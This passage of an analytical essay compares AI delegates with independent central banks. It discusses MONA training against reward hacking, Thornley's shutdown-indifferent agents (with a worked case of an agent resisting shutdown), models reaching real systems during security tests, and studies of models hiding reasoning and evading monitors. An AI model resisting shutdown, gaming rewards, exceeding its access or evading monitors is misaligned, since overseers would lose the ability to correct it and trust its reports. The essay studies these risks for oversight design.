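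MONA can also reduce an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because no overseer would have approved it. The researchers accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still detect and correct. But the programming experiment shows that an agent can score lower and still do better work when the measure is faulty.

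A cheaper overseer would make MONA more practical, but may also make it less effective. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect ratings in the grid game with ratings from a trained model. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original data with perfect ratings. This was a small pilot with at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the agent may just have needed more training. The lack of cheating is also not good evidence that the ratings are safe, because the agent hardly did anything.

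### Long plans without a stake in survival

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, lets the agent plan far ahead but tries to make it indifferent to when it shuts down. A trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start to its shutdown. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. For example, an agent that runs for two days might prefer earning its user $3 to earning $1. But it would have no preference between running for two days and running for three, however much more it could earn in three. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random.

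Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences would not give up anything to change its chances of shutdown, even though it chooses randomly about shutdown. Similarly, someone with no favourite flavour of ice cream may let a wheel decide, but they won't pay the seller to rig it. The table shows one of Thornley's examples, in which the agent can allow shutdown or give up 1 unit to make it less likely.

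| Choice | Total if it shuts down after one step | Total if it shuts down after two steps | Chance of running for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better by 1 unit at both lengths.

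The same agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 in the next step. Taking the $1 is better if the agent shuts down after one step, and waiting is better if it runs for two. Thornley adds assumptions under which the agent sums each option's earnings across the two possible lengths, ignoring how its choice affects the probability of each length. Taking the $1 earns $1 at either length, for a sum of $2. Waiting earns $0 or $3, for a sum of $3, so the agent invests.

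Developers can also weight the lengths differently. If the weights match a 10% chance of shutdown before each further step, a dollar one step later counts for 90 cents, as it does with δ = 0.9. Developers can therefore set the agent's patience without giving it a reason to protect itself.

### Tests and objections

Developers train this behaviour by running the agent repeatedly in the same environment, without letting it remember earlier runs, and reducing its reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the method on simple agents that collected coins in a grid. An agent could press a button to delay shutdown and reach a coin worth 3 instead of one worth 2. Ordinary agents nearly always pressed it, while the specially trained ones pressed it about half the time. The specially trained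 agents scored 0.90 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary agents.

That score measures how well an agent does given how long it runs, so it omits what the agent loses by not running longer. An agent that presses the button half the time collects coins worth about 2.5 on average instead of 3. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, because the agent would keep choosing at random however much more the longer run offered. The objection is sound, but the loss matters less when the principal decides how long the delegate runs, since a user who wants another year of service can leave the delegate on.

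*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. Training roughly halved the average probability that the language models would pay to influence the time of shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Another version of the study, under the same title, covers four models and reports that the share of answers that influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in conventionally trained models. These are real improvements in a setting the models had not trained on. But in theory, an agent with the right preferences would never pay to influence shutdown, and these models still did so fairly often.

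Thornley acknowledges that such agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1% chance of being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it stays on, it will earn another $100. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because it compares the options separately for each length of time it might run, and stealing brings in an extra dollar in each case. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to treat theft as bad. That works only if somebody notices in time and the damage is reversible.

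An agent might also arrange in advance for something else to keep it running only if it receives good news. This would raise its average result in the cases where it runs longer, even if it had no preference for running longer. Thornley thinks these arrangements would usually take more resources than they are worth, but nobody has tested this with capable agents.

### Do patience and safety have to conflict?

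A patient agent gains from resisting shutdown only if it expects to do better than whoever takes over. Caring about later outcomes doesn't by itself give it a reason to survive. For example, money that an assistant invests today can still grow after its user switches it off.

Suppose the agent can give up one step's earnings of 1 to disable its off switch, and a replacement would otherwise earn 0.95 per step. If the agent cares about total earnings, whoever earns them, it gains by resisting only if δ is above about 0.95, compared with 0.5 when there is no replacement. If the replacement is just as good, the agent never gains by resisting. But the agent judges the replacement by its own values, which may differ slightly from its user's. At δ = 0.99, it will resist if it thinks the replacement is more than about 1% worse. A more patient agent therefore needs values closer to its user's to accept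 being replaced.

One way to reduce this danger is to have the agent optimise only over a short horizon, as MONA does, and leave patience to the overseer or a written mandate. The agent then can't discover long-term strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, and the result depends on the overseer's patience. If a present-biased user rates the exercise at the moment of temptation, the agent learns to skip it, so the ratings would have to come from the user in advance or from someone else. People also can't rate thousands of decisions a day, so a large system would need a trained overseer much better than the one in Heath's pilot.

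Thornley's approach lets an agent plan far ahead without a stake in its own survival, but it doesn't stop the agent from gathering resources. If the agent in the first example gives equal weight to every possible length from 1 to 100 steps, gathering scores 8,190 and not gathering scores 5,050. The agent would let people switch it off, but they would have to realise that they should. The approach also gives up a useful incentive, because the threat of dismissal that can discipline a central banker doesn't work on a delegate that is indifferent to dismissal.

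For everyday tasks such as saving and exercise, an overseer's approval seems enough, because most people can recognise a sensible long-term step. The conflict between patience and safety is hardest to avoid when the best plan looks like a mistake to everyone who could approve it, because they could not then tell a far-sighted delegate from a badly misaligned one.

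## When is it legitimate to give power to unelected experts?

A delegate can be patient, safe and good at its job and still have no right to decide for other people. Someone who lets an assistant manage their savings has consented, and that is usually enough to make the arrangement legitimate. A public delegate also binds people who opposed its appointment. If its decisions go against these people, they will want a better reason to accept the outcome than the delegate's patience.

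Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, contrasts two ways of thinking about government in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker 2020). Economists imagine a benevolent planner and ask how to carry out the plan, whereas constitutional thinkers worry that whoever holds power will abuse it. Tucker thinks legitimacy matters most when policy fails, as it sometimes will. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points out that voters can throw out a failed government without losing faith in the system, but they can't vote out a central banker. He also argues that expertise alone doesn't justify delegation, because experts could publish advice and leave the decision to ministers.

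### Tucker's conditions

Tucker would insulate an agency from everyday politics only if elected politicians have real trouble committing to the policy it would run. Monetary policy qualifies because of the inflation bias, and Tucker adds a constitutional reason. Surprise inflation works like a tax on lenders that no parliament has voted for. If the government owes 100 and prices rise 10% more than lenders expected, the debt loses about 9 in real value. He concludes that ministers are the last people who should control the creation of money. But a commitment problem can't be enough to justify delegation. If it were, officials would end up running almost everything, since governments have commitment problems in every area of policy.

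The public must also broadly agree on the policy's purpose. Hardly anyone campaigns for high and unstable inflation, but Tucker considers opinion on environmental policy too divided for an insulated agency. This condition therefore rules out delegating some of the decisions for which people most want a patient delegate.

The legislature must then set a goal that outsiders can check. A target of 2% inflation passes this test, but an instruction to pursue "price stability and full employment over the medium to long term" does not, because almost any result could satisfy it. Legislators should also understand what they have delegated. Tucker doubts many of them could explain the economic concepts in a formula for setting interest rates, but expects they could explain why low inflation is good. He therefore prefers a precise goal to a precise formula.

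Tucker's most demanding condition is that the agency should make no major choices about who gains and loses, or about a society's basic values. The condition allows side effects on people's incomes if the mandate already settles what to do. Monetary policy has large side effects. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates costs a borrower with a $500,000 variable-rate mortgage about $5,000 a year, while savers gain and some workers lose their jobs. Tucker and his critics mainly disagree about whether central banks meet this condition.

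An insulated agency also has to explain its decisions in language the public understands. Tucker accepts that it may need to delay publishing some things, and he wants central banks to compare their interest rates with standard formulas and explain any departures. Finally, an agency should announce its emergency plans in advance and never exceed its powers during an emergency. Central banks have found this difficult. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Central Bank (ECB) moved from setting short-term interest rates to lending banks as much as they asked for, and by the end of 2018 it had also bought €2.6 trillion of bonds.

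Tucker (2023), in *Unelected Power*, says that keeping a suitable task under political control wastes an opportunity to improve welfare. He considers delegating an unsuitable task a more serious mistake because it creates a legitimacy problem that no redesign can fix.

### Why would an official stick to the goal?

Kydland and Prescott explained why a government would gain from following a rule, but not why the person in charge would follow it. Tucker finds an answer in a 2007 paper by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini on which tasks society should give to politicians and which to officials. In their model, the politician wants to do well enough to win the next election, while the official wants a reputation for ability among peers or future employers.

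The difference affects how hard they work. Suppose results depend on ability, effort and luck, and luck has a variance of 1. If ability also has a variance of 1, an extra 0.1 units of effort raises the politician's chance of re-election by about 2.8 percentage points and the official's reputation by 0.05. If the variance of ability is 16, the same effort raises the politician's chance by only about 1 point, because the election now depends mostly on ability. But the official's reputation rises by 0.094, because peers attribute nearly all of a good result to ability.

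Alesina and Tabellini conclude that unelected officials are suited to technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort and it is uncertain who has that ability. Either politicians or officials could handle redistribution, depending on how precisely society can instruct the official. In related work, they found that politicians do better when public preferences may change or when a policy's winners need to compensate its losers, and that officials do better when there is time inconsistency or when powerful interests have a lot at stake.

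The official in this model can resist short-term popularity without extra patience because an audience other than voters judges them. This is useful for institutional design because it is easier to choose an official's audience than their values. But it works only if the audience cares about the goal the legislature set, and central bankers' peers may care more about the interests of finance.

Politicians also might not delegate the tasks that society would want them to. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, they prefer to keep control of redistribution even when an official would do it better. They may be more willing to give up decisions that lose votes. Morris (2025), in *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, quotes the economist Eric Leeper describing independence as "a gift from elected officials to themselves", since it gives them someone to blame.

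### Do central bankers already make political choices?

After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It decided not to raise interest rates, arguing that doing so would put 250,000 people out of work. The Bundesbank made the opposite choice after German reunification, when it kept inflation down but caused a deep recession. Van ’t Klooster uses these cases in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* to argue that central bankers make political choices even when their main goal is stable prices.

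In Rogoff's terms, an inflation target specifies what π should be but not how much weight, λ, the bank should put on output when the two conflict. Many mandates don't even set the target. Japan's law requires price stability without defining it, and the ECB chose its own inflation target. The ECB must also support the EU's general economic policies, whose aims include peace and cultural diversity. The US Federal Reserve has to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the law doesn't specify what to do if these conflict.

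Van ’t Klooster still thinks delegation can be legitimate. He rejects the economist Paul Samuelson's principle that elected governments should always be able to reverse experts' decisions. That principle would also rule out independent competition authorities, and it would deny voters an independent central bank even if they wanted one. He argues that a government should instead show that better policy makes up for its loss of control. This was easier to show before 2008, when central banks mainly set one interest rate. Since then, the ECB has bought the bonds of particular companies, including a gambling firm, a luxury-goods group and a budget airline. Van ’t Klooster wants mandates to specify how to weigh competing goals, governments to have more influence over the tools, and central bankers to come from a wider range of backgrounds.

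His argument bears on patience, which defenders of independence often say central bankers have and governments lack. Caring about low inflation in the long run was perhaps the main moral quality the job once needed, but it doesn't qualify anyone to weigh inequality against financial stability. A patient delegate also has other preferences. For example, Van ’t Klooster cites research showing that central bankers from the financial sector favour higher interest rates than those from government.

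Morris, a legal scholar, makes the stronger objection that central banks fail Tucker's own condition, because raising interest rates to fight inflation moves income from borrowers to banks and from workers to the owners of capital. A bill of rights also takes power from the majority, but to protect vulnerable minorities, whereas she thinks an independent central bank protects people who are already powerful. She wants elected governments to keep final authority, and proposes compulsory saving and a public job guarantee to control inflation with less unemployment.

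Tucker replies that people of all political views value stable prices. He also notes that central banks became independent when economists had largely stopped believing in a lasting trade-off between inflation and jobs. Without such a trade-off, a central bank cannot permanently reduce employment by keeping inflation low, and the elected government can use taxes and benefits to help those who lose in the meantime. Morris answers that a government that has to repair the effects of a decision should help make it.

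The reply works better for the long-run target than for the response to shocks. After an oil shock, λ determines how many people lose their jobs, and someone out of work for two years gains little from employment being normal on average. Leaving control with ministers would not avoid the problem, since inflation also redistributes income. Brookings' *Challenges to independence* adds that inflation has often followed when central banks gave in to sustained political pressure. It seems reasonable to let the bank set interest rates but ask the legislature to say roughly how much unemployment it would accept to bring inflation down faster.

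### Narrower mandates and fewer tools

The economist John Cochrane criticises central banks for the opposite reason. In Chicago Booth's *Does the US Need an Independent Fed?*, he argues that the Fed has made decisions that belong to elected politicians, such as whether to support mortgage lending and rescue financial firms. Like Rogoff, he thinks that independence achieves little unless the central banker dislikes inflation more than the government does. He points out that governments are also tempted to tax investments once people have made them, yet nobody hands taxation to an independent agency.

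He proposes a narrow mandate, limited tools and stronger accountability. If an emergency requires more, he wants Congress to openly suspend the rules and take responsibility. This is close to Tucker's condition on emergencies, but it relies on Congress to act quickly in a crisis, which it may not do.

Garicano (2026), in *Lessons from Europe on the Limits of Central Bank Independence*, tests the package against European experience. The ECB has a narrow mandate, strong independence and a treaty that forbids it to finance governments. Garicano argues that its independence has still "leaked", as the needs of governments, the financial system and climate policy came to influence the bank and emergency tools became permanent. Cochrane could answer that the ECB had a narrow mandate but too many tools. Even so, the case suggests that a delegate's role can grow without a change in the law that describes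 it.

### What accountability costs

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct, others can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. Holding a delegate accountable in any of these ways can bring back the short-term pressure that delegation was supposed to remove.

Openness can make people more cautious. In 1993, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and that the public would eventually read them. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after. They found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and that the benefit probably outweighed the harm. The Fed now publishes transcripts after about five years, which gives members some freedom to speak and still lets historians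 judge them.

When an agency has to answer to legislators, they get a chance to press for what they want. Tucker reduces this risk by dividing accountability in two. The agency answers to the legislature for how it used its powers, and legislators answer to the public for granting and continuing those powers. In practice, politicians may avoid their part. Morris reports that when a journalist asked about interest rates in 2003, Australia's prime minister, John Howard, replied, "I'm not here to explain the Reserve Bank's decision". The decision wasn't his, but his government was still responsible for the arrangement that left it to the bank.

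Consequences for poor performance are the hardest part of accountability to reconcile with patience. Suppose a rise in interest rates increases unemployment for two years and lowers inflation in the third. A central banker whom ministers could dismiss every year would face two bad reviews before the benefit appeared, and would probably not raise rates. Longer terms solve this but can remove the consequences altogether. Members of the ECB's executive board serve a single eight-year term, so they have no reason to please anyone to keep their jobs, but they also have little to fear if they do badly. In the United States, the Fed's chair can be reappointed, and the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term in May 2022, when inflation was above 8%.

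The best compromise is probably to judge a delegate on several years' results and on the quality of its reasoning at the time. That works for a central bank because the results arrive within a few years. A delegate that plans for the next century would retire, or its operators would replace it, long before anyone could judge the outcome, so reviewers could assess only its reasoning.

### Who speaks for people who are not yet born?

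Future people can't vote, protest or bargain, so elected governments have a reason to neglect them. This may be the best moral argument for a patient public delegate. The argument does not depend on present bias, because even voters who carry out all their plans may give too little weight to future people.

But future people also can't appoint a representative or dismiss one who misjudges their interests. In the debate over Germany's debt limit, one side could say that future taxpayers need less debt and the other that they need better railways, and neither side can ask them. Parents and guardians also decide for people who can't vote, but courts can remove them, and the children can eventually complain.

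The number of future people makes the problem worse. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years, roughly sixteen times as many as are alive now. A representative who could cast a vote for each of them would decide every election. A person can think that every future life counts fully and still reject this arrangement, because how much someone's interests matter doesn't settle who has the authority to act on them.

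Morris, a critic of entrenched institutions, warns that they could let one generation of economists impose its view of inflation on later generations, who might improve on the ideas of the 1990s. A delegate meant to protect future people can also take choices away from them. It should therefore be easier for later legislatures to change the delegate's mandate than for the current government to ignore it.

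Some countries have created offices that represent future people but have no power to make decisions for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations to which those bodies must publish a response. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 that could ask for time to comment on bills, but appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Such offices are weak, as the Israeli case shows. Stronger powers would be easier to justify if the legislature had set a specific goal, such as a limit on emissions, and the delegate only had to keep to it.

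### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have argued in public about a broader version of this question. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. On this view, it becomes irrational or even unethical for humans to keep control once AI can prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

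The report also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

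Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

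Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reports that these limits would evolve over time and that developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. He thinks this amounts to having no limits. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

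The companies' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests, since all three say that people should stay in control of society. But all three also sell systems that take over more and more decisions, so their statements are weak evidence about what they will build. The difficult part is determining which decisions count as governing.

Tucker's conditions help more here than the distinction between governing and completing tasks. Nearly everyone shares the goal of driving a car safely, and others can check whether it is met. "Life-critical" covers both reading a scan and choosing which patient gets a transplant, but the choice of patient fails one of Tucker's conditions because it decides who gains and who loses. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. This would fail the same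 condition even if the systems did it well.

Delegating many tasks can add up to a large transfer of power, even if each task is acceptable to delegate on its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI replaces human work and thinking, voting and consumer choice may lose their influence without any single moment of takeover. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will come to run governments and companies. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

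### An AI system in charge of a reserve fund

Tucker wrote his conditions for agencies run by people, but they can also be a test for a public AI delegate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* applies them to the Fed and two American financial regulators, and suggests they would work far beyond finance. Suppose a state saves money in good years to pay for schools and hospitals in recessions, and considers letting an AI system manage the fund. The system could invest the money, apply a rule for when to release it, or decide how much the state should save.

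| Condition | Investing the money | Releasing it under a rule | Deciding how much to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real commitment problem | Partly: ministers may favour local firms | Yes | Yes |
| Settled public preferences | Mostly | Mostly, once the legislature has debated the rule | No |
| Goal that others can check | Only against a benchmark | Yes | No |
| No major choices about who gains and loses | Yes, if the legislature decides what to exclude | Yes, if the rule says who receives the money | No |
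| Transparency | Yes, with a delay for planned trades | Yes | Only about the reasoning |
| Provision for emergencies | Possible | Essential | Possible |

Releasing money under a rule suits the system best. The legislature could require the fund to pay out when revenue falls more than 5% below its trend, and the system would estimate the trend, much as Chile's panels estimate the long-run price of copper. Ministers have a reason to call an ordinary year a bad one, so there is a real commitment problem. Anyone could compare the published estimate with other forecasts. If a flood or a war created a need that the rule did not foresee, the legislature could release the money by an open vote without giving the system extra powers.

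Skill at investing can take decades to verify. Suppose a good system earns 1 percentage point a year more than a standard mix of shares and bonds, but luck moves the yearly difference by about 3 points in either direction. It would take about 36 years to tell its skill from luck with reasonable confidence. A legislature that wants to hold the system to account sooner would have to keep it close to the standard mix, which would also prevent most of the long-term bets that might justify using a patient investor.

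Deciding how much to save means choosing between generations, so it doesn't meet most of the conditions for delegation, even though there is a real temptation to save too little. The system could still show how each level of saving would affect a recession in five or twenty years, and the legislature could vote on how much to save. An official with the power to suspend the system would also have to appear before the legislature to answer for the fund.

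## Where does the central bank comparison fail for AI?

Independent central banks are the best evidence that a delegate can resist a temptation its principal would give in to. But they work under conditions that a general-purpose AI assistant mostly lacks. The table compares the two on seven of these conditions and shows whether careful design could supply what is missing.

| Condition | Central bank | General-purpose AI delegate | Could design restore it? |
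|---|---|---|---|
| One published goal that outsiders can measure | Usually an inflation target | Many goals, mostly unstated | Yes, for a single task |
| Known preferences | Speeches, votes and a career to go on | Choices that vary with the wording of a request | Partly, through testing |
| A problem that arises from other people's expectations | Yes | Only if others react to the delegate | Present bias doesn't require it |
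| Narrow powers | A few financial instruments | Any tool its user connects | Yes, if someone else enforces the limits |
| Officials whom the principal can replace one at a time | Yes | One update can change every copy | Partly, by using several models |
| Overseers who can judge the work | Mostly | Less and less | Yes, where results are visible and come soon |
| Appointment by the public's representatives | Yes | A private developer sets its dispositions | Partly, through public contracts |

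### One job or many

A savings assistant can have a goal as clear as a central bank's, such as three months' expenses in an emergency account by December. But if the same assistant also plans holidays, answers emails and does the shopping, no single number measures how well it has served its user, because a shortfall in one area may have made possible a gain in another.

A government choosing a central banker can look at the candidates' records, and Rogoff thought even rough knowledge of their preferences might be enough. A developer has better evidence in one respect, because it can give a model the same decision a thousand times. But the results are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and a model's apparent patience can change merely because it writes out its reasoning.

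Central banks also have few powers. They can't raise taxes or read people's letters, whereas a general-purpose assistant may be able to spend money, send messages and run programs. Developers can restrict these abilities, but the restrictions may fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. A limit on a savings assistant is therefore safer if the saver's bank enforces it by refusing transfers than if it is only written in the assistant's instructions.

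### Who reacts to the delegate?

Rogoff's conservative central banker helps because wage-setters expect less inflation from someone who dislikes it more than society does. An assistant that gets its user to exercise doesn't need to change anyone else's expectations. The only problem is the user's present bias, so the assistant should share the user's long-term preferences. Rogoff's argument for a delegate who disagrees with its principal doesn't apply.

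The comparison does apply when an assistant deals with other people on its user's behalf. Suppose an insurer can raise a customer's premium by 20, and the customer would pay up to 30 to avoid the time and trouble of switching to another insurer. The customer would rather pay the increase than switch, so the insurer raises the premium. If the customer had an assistant that always switched after an increase, and the insurer knew this, it would not raise the premium. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a delegate that would make the worse choice at the time produces the better outcome, provided that others can see its policy and the principal can't easily overrule it.

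An AI system might do better than a person when negotiating with an insurer. The insurer can learn how a widely used model behaves from thousands of earlier customers, so the model's refusal to give in is easier to believe than a single customer's threat. But the insurer can also learn the model's weaknesses that way.

### One model, a million principals

Suppose a million people who each earn $50,000 a year ask for advice on how much to save. If each has a different human adviser, many will be told to save too much or too little, but the errors will partly cancel out. If they all follow the advice of one model that recommends saving 2 percentage points too much, together they will spend $1 billion a year less than they should. Businesses would notice the drop in sales even if no user noticed a mistake.

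A central bank's errors also affect everyone at once, but they show up in a published inflation figure that economists debate every month. A model's errors are harder to detect because they are spread over many private conversations, and each user sees only their own. To find them, somebody would have to collect the advice and compare it with what the users wanted, which would raise privacy problems.

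Shared errors are especially dangerous in financial markets, where many investors acting on the same advice can turn a fall in prices into a crash. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025) reports on a survey of ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion. Their main concern about AI was that it could "accelerate future crises".

A developer can correct a model for all its users in one update, which is much faster than retraining a million human advisers. But a private company can also change the patience of a million delegates overnight, for commercial reasons or by accident. By contrast, a US president can normally replace the Fed's governors only gradually, and the Senate has to confirm each choice.

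Governments could get back some of this control when they buy AI systems. A contract could fix the model's version for a set period, give auditors access to it, and require legislative approval for any change to how it weighs later outcomes. A public body could also use models from several developers and replace them one at a time, although models with similar training may make similar mistakes. The same problem arises if overseers use the delegate's own model to check its work, because a shared mistake could look like agreement. This could happen at central banks, where OpenAI's models were the most popular in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), according to a headline in Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence*.

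### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a large enough gap in ability between a delegate and its overseers would undermine accountability as a whole. A central bank publishes its reasoning and answers questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If its reasoning is obscure, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are evasive, politicians can appoint someone else. According to Rost, all three checks depend on overseers who can judge the work for themselves. Overseers who are far less able than the delegate can't follow its reasoning, evaluate its answers or tell when it should be dismissed.

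Suppose three checks each catch 80% of serious errors. If they work independently, 0.8% of those errors get past all three. If they all rely on the same few experts, and so miss the same errors, 20% do. The checks on real central banks fall somewhere in between, since legislators, journalists and markets often rely on the same economists. Most of those economists misjudged inflation in 2021, as the Fed did.

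Rost's conclusion is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the delegate well enough for these checks to work. Rost therefore explains what would happen beyond that point, but not whether a particular system has reached it. Rost also underrates penalties that don't require overseers to evaluate the delegate. If a delegation lapses every year, the principal can end it without showing that the delegate made a mistake. Rost would reply that a sufficiently capable system might get around the expiry date, which is a reason to have someone other than the delegate control its access to money and computers.

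The argument is weaker still for narrow systems with visible results. A saver can see whether the emergency account is full without understanding how an assistant reasons. Rost accepts that people may be able to judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning, and suggests limiting AI systems to areas where this is possible.

But even a narrow system can escape scrutiny. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores if they also received warnings about its limitations. The program was a simple statistical model, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. The court couldn't examine how it worked because the developer treated this as a trade secret. Secrecy prevented oversight here, rather than a gap in ability,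 so the remedy is simpler. A government can refuse to buy a system whose developer won't disclose how it works.

### What the monitoring evidence adds

Today's general-purpose models are much harder to oversee than COMPAS would be with full disclosure. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

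凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes several of the tests. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, and at evading a monitor that saw only their actions. Some considered whether they were being tested.

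The trend may continue as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, links how well a model predicts text, which developers try to improve in the first stage of training, to its ability to reason without writing anything down. It also found that later stages of training can give models more control over the reasoning they do write.

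This supports Rost's central point better than the hypothetical case does. Written reasoning, records of actions and pre-release tests are supposed to be separate checks, and all of them are getting weaker as models become more capable. However, the models in these tests were hard to monitor because they left things unwritten or avoided detection, not because humans couldn't understand their reasoning. Rost treats the first problem as one that better engineering might solve. Monitoring also still works in many cases. 凤凰网 reports that monitors caught almost all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

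An AI delegate's reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, which matters most when its results come late. Overseers of a delegate that invests in flood defences for 2100, for example, would have to judge it by its reasoning. The same applies to methods such as MONA, in which an overseer rates each step without seeing how it turns out.

### A narrow mandate, few tools and a fixed term

The comparison with central banks works best for an AI system that does one job. Suppose a household lets an AI assistant move up to $500 a month from the household's current account to its savings account. The assistant can't withdraw the money, open other accounts or borrow. Its mandate is to save $4,000 within a year without letting the current account fall below $1,000. The arrangement ends after twelve months unless the household renews it.

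Such an assistant would meet most of the conditions in the table. Anyone with the bank statements could check whether it had kept to its mandate, and the bank would enforce the limits. Even if its preferences were badly wrong, it could do no more than move $6,000 a year between the household's accounts. This limit would hold even if the household couldn't follow the assistant's reasoning or the assistant behaved badly.

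One objection is that a job this narrow hardly needs AI. A standing order can move $300 every payday, and a lock on the account can stop withdrawals. The assistant is worth having only if it uses judgement, for example by saving less in a month when the boiler breaks. But the more discretion it has, the harder it is to check, just as it is harder to evaluate a central banker's response to an oil shock than to check whether average inflation was on target.

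The limits on a public AI system may also loosen over time, and Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislators might give the system more tasks because it did the first one well, it might exceed its powers in a crisis with everyone's approval afterwards, and it might face problems that are not clearly inside or outside its mandate. The European Central Bank's role grew in similar ways. Rost suggests making the mandate hard to extend, agreeing on emergency procedures in advance, and letting an independent body settle disputes about the mandate's boundaries. A fixed term would also help if renewal required a new decision on each power rather than a single vote on the whole arrangement.

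### Early trials in central banking

No central bank is known to have handed interest rate decisions to an AI system. The European Central Bank has used a machine-learning model since the end of 2022 to help prepare its decisions, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). In a survey reported by NDTV, more than 60% of central banks said AI did not yet support their core operations. Those that used AI did so mainly to summarise data or scan markets, and one participant said that "decisions must remain with people" (finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks*). In a separate survey of 48 central banks' risk departments, 19 did not use AI, according to Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*.

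AI systems can imitate a central bank's decisions fairly well. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), several language models played members of the Fed's rate-setting committee, debated the economic data and voted. They correctly predicted 93.75% of the decisions in 2023 and 2024. That is useful for an investor, but a system that copies the Fed this well would presumably copy its mistakes too.

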